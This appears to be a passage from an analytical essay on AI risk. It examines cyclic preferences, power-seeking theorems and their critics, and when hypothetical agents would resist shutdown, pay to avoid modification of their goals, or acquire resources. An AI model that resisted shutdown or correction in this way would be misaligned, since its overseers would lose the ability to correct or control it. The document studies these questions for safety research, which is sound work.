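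The two findings are compatible. A model's ranking of outcomes may determine what it recommends when given options, without leading it to work harder to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Choices between pairs of outcomes measure only the effect on recommendations. To measure the effect on effort, researchers have to give a model a way to make its preferred outcome more likely and see whether the model uses it without being asked.

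## Goal-directedness and power-seeking without a utility function

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, it would show only that a system can be represented as a utility maximizer. Arguments about AI risk usually depend on the system being goal-directed, and a system can have either property without the other.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Imagine a robot whose motors run on the output of a random number generator. It twitches, and nobody would call it goal-directed. But an observer can still write down a utility function that it maximizes. After any history h, let the utility of an action a be

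U(h,a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a point at every step. If a different movement would have kept it running longer, it could have collected more points later. The function must therefore also give no points after the first departure from the robot's actual behaviour, so that no other behaviour scores higher.

The same method can explain away a money pump. Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it likes bananas more than apples at noon, carrots more than bananas at one o'clock, and apples more than carrots at two. These preferences contain no cycle, because an apple at noon and an apple at two are different outcomes.

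Representability alone therefore predicts nothing about what a system will do, and the informativeness premise fails unless something limits the utility functions.

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that it is only meant to give a mathematical description of agents that already pursue outcomes. There are good reasons to expect such agents, since people want systems that can carry out long plans and developers often train systems by scoring results. A training process that rewards a robot for reaching its destination will penalize driving in circles, whether the robot does it because its preferences are cyclic or because it likes circular routes. But this case for expecting goal-directed agents depends on what developers reward, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not strengthen it.

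Another proposal is to consider only simple utility functions over outcomes. If the fruit trader wants money, no function of its final possessions explains its trades, because it ends up with its original apple and three pennies fewer. The twitching robot's function is about as long as the record of its movements, while "the number of chess games won" is short and helps to predict moves in new positions. A system that maximizes a function of this second kind is predictable, but whether a particular system does so depends on the system and can't be deduced from any axiom. The restriction to final outcomes also excludes some sensible agents, such as one that keeps a promise because it made the promise.

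### Planning with cyclic preferences

An agent can also plan well without a utility function. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) shows how to compute the best plan for an agent with SSB preferences that faces a series of uncertain decisions. A follow-up, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues), illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of three dice and the higher roll wins.

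| Die | Possible rolls |
|---|---|
| A | 1 (one time in six), 4 (five times in six) |
| B | 3 (five times in six), 6 (one time in six) |
| C | 2 or 5 (equally often) |

Let φ(X,Y) be the chance that X beats Y minus the chance that X loses to Y. Then φ(A,B) = 14/36, φ(B,C) = 6/36 and φ(C,A) = 6/36, so the preferences form a cycle. In the sequential version of the problem, the player first decides whether to throw A. If she doesn't, she chooses between B and C.

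The 2015 algorithm uses what computer scientists call a double oracle. It builds up a mixture of plans as follows.

1. Start with any plan.
2. Find the plan that does best against the current mixture. This is an ordinary reward-maximizing problem, in which the reward for each final outcome is its φ score against the mixture.
3. Add that plan to the list, and find a mixture of the listed plans that none of them beats.
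4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no plan at all beats the mixture.

Suppose we start with B. The best reply is A, so we add it. Since A beats B, the best mixture of these two is A alone. The best reply to A is C, so we add that too. None of the three dice beats the mixture 3/13 A, 3/13 B and 7/13 C, and no other plan does either, so the search ends. The planner maximizes a reward in every round, but the reward changes whenever the mixture does.

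The player has to keep to this plan. If she decides not to throw A, she must then throw C seven times in ten, although B beats C. A sophisticated player who decided step by step would expect to throw B at the second choice. Since A beats B, she would always throw A, and a rival who threw C would beat her seven times in twelve.

Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues tested their algorithm by computing optimal plans for a television contest under several versions of φ. The algorithm requires the probabilities in advance and must store every plan in the mixture. The follow-up removes both requirements by learning from experience. Gilbert and colleagues ran it for ten million steps on each of four problems: the dice, a quiz show, a small grid with a preference cycle among three of its corners, and a car race. In all four, the best rival plan's advantage over the learner's record fell towards zero.

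In the race, driving faster raised the risk of leaving the track. The learner preferred finishing to elimination and a quicker finish to a slower one. It tried to beat a rival who faced the same race. The researchers compared it with three ordinary learners, which lost one point for each unit of time and a fixed number of points for elimination.

| Learner | Eliminated | Average time if finished | SSB learner wins | SSB learner loses |
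|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB | 41% | 5.29 | | |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

An ordinary reward with a penalty of 10 did almost as well. The SSB learner's advantage was that nobody had to find that penalty by trial and error. The learner's preferences over race results also had no cycles, so the dice and the grid are better evidence that an agent can plan with cyclic preferences.

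Planning with SSB preferences is harder in one respect. An expected utility maximizer can work backwards, since the best plan for the whole problem contains the best plan for each part. In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) point out that this fails for SSB preferences. They prove that finding the best plan without randomizing is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. If the agent may randomize, a fast method exists.

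Even an agent with complete and transitive preferences may have no best plan, according to *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023). For example, an agent might prefer higher chances of A to lower ones, but rank certainty last. Whatever chance below 100% it chooses, a slightly higher one is better.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) extend these methods to long tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. They compare two policies by drawing a random moment from the long run of each and asking which moment is better. They prove that there is always an unbeaten policy that depends only on the current situation, and that a computer can find it about as easily as it can find the best policy for ordinary rewards. They then trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,048 steps. In one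 task with cyclic preferences, the best policy for a robot arm is to trace a circle with its fingertip. The arm circles because no other pattern of movement beats that one, and it pays no fee for each lap, although an observer might suspect it of wasting energy like Omohundro's driver.

The proofs assume that under any fixed policy, the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. This assumption excludes permanent shutdowns that the agent could avoid, because an agent that starts switched off stays off, while one that starts switched on may stay on. The proofs therefore don't show whether agents with cyclic preferences resist shutdown.

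### Which agents tend to keep their options open?

Omohundro derived self-preservation and resource acquisition from a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that similar tendencies arise under many other ways of choosing.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has each utility in two of the six possible orders. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives.

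| How Pac-Man chooses | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest utility | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Higher utility exponentially more likely | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| At random among all outcomes | 67% | 67% | 67% |

No rule favours death in more than two of the six orders. Even a Pac-Man that minimizes utility survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive.

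The general result concerns a set A of outcomes, a larger set B, and a decision rule with adjustable settings, such as the utilities above. The rule is retargetable from A to B if swapping the labels on outcomes turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such swaps for each setting, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Three conditions must hold:

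- Each swap makes the agent favour B.
- Each swapped setting is one that the agent could have.
- No two swaps lead to the same setting, so the count includes nothing twice.

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because the ghost can trade places with the cherry or with the apple. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the setting never changes its choice.

Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on what it chooses between. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five buttons. Suppose he dies unless he presses "down". An agent that picks buttons for their own sake, and is retargetable across buttons, will usually press one of the other four and die. An agent that picks among later outcomes will usually press "down", because most outcomes require it to survive. The twitching robot is of the first kind, so the theorem gives no reason to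 expect it to seek power. An agent can tend to seek power without maximizing utility, but it has to steer towards outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning method, cannot learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can make it seek anything outside. A method that explores well can learn to fetch whatever its designers reward, including things outside that room. The paper also lists cases in which its results cause no concern, such as an AI system aligned with human interests.

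### Objections to the theorems

The theorems show how many settings favour an outcome, but this number is not the outcome's probability, because developers do not pick a reward by shuffling labels at random. A company that wants an assistant to accept shutdown will look for the unusual settings under which it does, and we cannot tell from the count how hard these are to find.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow: an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards certain choices but is not guaranteed to make them.

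The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as power. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough form of the thesis. In the Pac-Man example, avoiding a ghost keeps two outcomes available, but that is very different from taking control away from people. A chess program beats every human without trying to take over its computer, because it chooses only among chess moves.

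*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls a kernel of truth in the thesis, but concedes that the thesis often makes no prediction, because in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, an agent choosing between more money and more political allies would gain power either way.

Turner himself has reservations. In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post about the paper, he writes that the results are informative about agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He considers the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided.

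These objections weaken the inference from having a goal to seeking dangerous amounts of power. They apply to utility maximizers as much as to other agents, so they don't show whether cyclic preferences make an agent safer.

### Shutdown and the place of the cycle

The decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli check depend on expected utilities, which an agent with cyclic preferences lacks. But their general theorem allows any kind of setting, including a table of φ values. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, stay on and do task X, or stay on and do task Y, and its preferences among these outcomes form a cycle with the same strengths as in the budget example (40, 10 and 10).

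If the agent plans with a maximal lottery, it chooses each outcome with probability proportional to φ between the other two. There are six ways to assign the three outcomes to places in the cycle. In two of them, the strength of 40 lies between X and Y, and the agent switches off with probability 2/3. In the other four, it switches off with probability 1/6. So even with cyclic preferences, the agent is more likely to stay on than to switch off in four of the six cases, as Pac-Man is when he maximizes utility.

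A sophisticated agent that decides step by step behaves very differently. Suppose it prefers being off to X, X to Y, and Y to being off. If it stayed on, it would do X, but it prefers being off to X, so it switches off. With all three preferences reversed, it would do Y if it stayed on, but it prefers being off to Y, so it switches off again. All six assignments give the same result. As in agenda manipulation, the option compared last wins, which here is the off switch. This agent is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

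That safety is fragile. If the agent must first decide whether to do X, and can choose between Y and the off switch only after declining X, it will always do X. Someone who knows the agent's preferences but not the order of its decisions cannot tell whether it will switch off.

The result also requires shutdown to be part of the cycle. More plausibly, an agent has cyclic preferences among several tasks and prefers all of them to being off. Suppose the budget agent prefers each of A, B and C to shutdown by 50, with money counted as before. It will pay anything below 50 to stay on, however it chooses among the three proposals. If resisting works only half the time, it will still pay anything below 25. *The Veto Variable* argues that such cases need no convergence theorem, since an early shutdown defeats any goal that takes time to achieve.

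Thornley's proposal to train agents with preferential gaps between shutdown times works on exactly this comparison. Cyclic preferences among tasks leave it untouched.

### Resources that help and options that don't

More resources can improve every outcome in the cycle. Suppose that each budget has a 50% chance of passing, that more computing power would raise it to 90%, and that the agent prefers any of the three budgets to no budget by 50. If it keeps the same mixture of A, B and C, the extra computing power is worth

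(0.9 − 0.5) × 50 = 20

to it. It will pay anything below that. A utility maximizer with a gap of 50 between success and failure would pay the same.

The case is different when resources only add options. An expected utility maximizer is never worse off with another free option, since it can ignore it. If the budget agent could have only A, it would pay up to 10 to add C, which it prefers to A by 10. But if B and C were added together, it would plan to choose the maximal lottery, which ties with A, so it would pay nothing for the larger menu. A sophisticated agent that decides step by step may even pay to have fewer options, as it does in the upfront pump.

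The inference from having goals to seeking power holds for an agent with cyclic preferences if power means being better at whatever the agent ends up doing. The inference is weaker if power means being able to reach more outcomes, which is how the theorems usually measure it. Money and computing power generally provide both kinds of power, but they will often improve the agent's performance more than they widen its options.

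### Protecting cyclic preferences

Omohundro's chess robot resists any change to its goal because a successor with another goal would win fewer games. The budget agent has much less reason to resist some changes. Suppose its designers want to turn it into an agent that always funds A. Without the change, it would choose the maximal lottery, and it is indifferent between that lottery and A. So before the draw, it would give up nothing to prevent the change, even though the change would remove the cycle in its preferences.

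Suppose that after the draw, the agent will keep what it drew unless a change replaces it with A. If it drew C, it would pay up to 10 to prevent the change. If it drew B, it would pay up to 40 to bring the change about.

This indifference extends only to changes within the cycle. The delegates' fourth proposal, D, loses to the maximal lottery by 65, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 65 to avoid being changed into one that always funds D. The agent thus protects the part of its preferences that works like a ranking. If a system trained on general preferences has a cycle among writing styles but prefers any working program to a broken one, it has the usual reason to resist a change that would make it write broken programs.

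### How goal-directed are current systems?

A useful measure of goal-directedness has to avoid the problem of the twitching robot. One way is to choose the goal and then test how well a system pursues it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a goal and tested how far they used their abilities to achieve it. Performance on the task alone doesn't show this, because a model may fail through lack of skill. The researchers therefore estimated each model's abilities on smaller tasks and compared those estimates with how it performed when it needed the same skills for a larger goal. For example, a model that can measure a block accurately might still take too few measurements when it has to build the tallest possible tower.

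Most of the models fell short of what their abilities allowed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance. Prompts urging it to try harder had only a moderate effect. These results describe models from early 2025, and agents can now carry out much longer tasks.

The measure also covers only assigned goals. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models' own rankings of outcomes did not affect their effort, so the assigned goal is probably the better guide to what an agent will do during a job.

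Today's coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They look for the cause of a fault, try a repair, run the tests and start again if the tests fail. They can do this without anyone first establishing that their preferences are transitive. If someone stops an agent halfway through, it has not fixed the fault, even if its preferences form a cycle in which it prefers Python to Rust, Rust to Go, and Go to Python.
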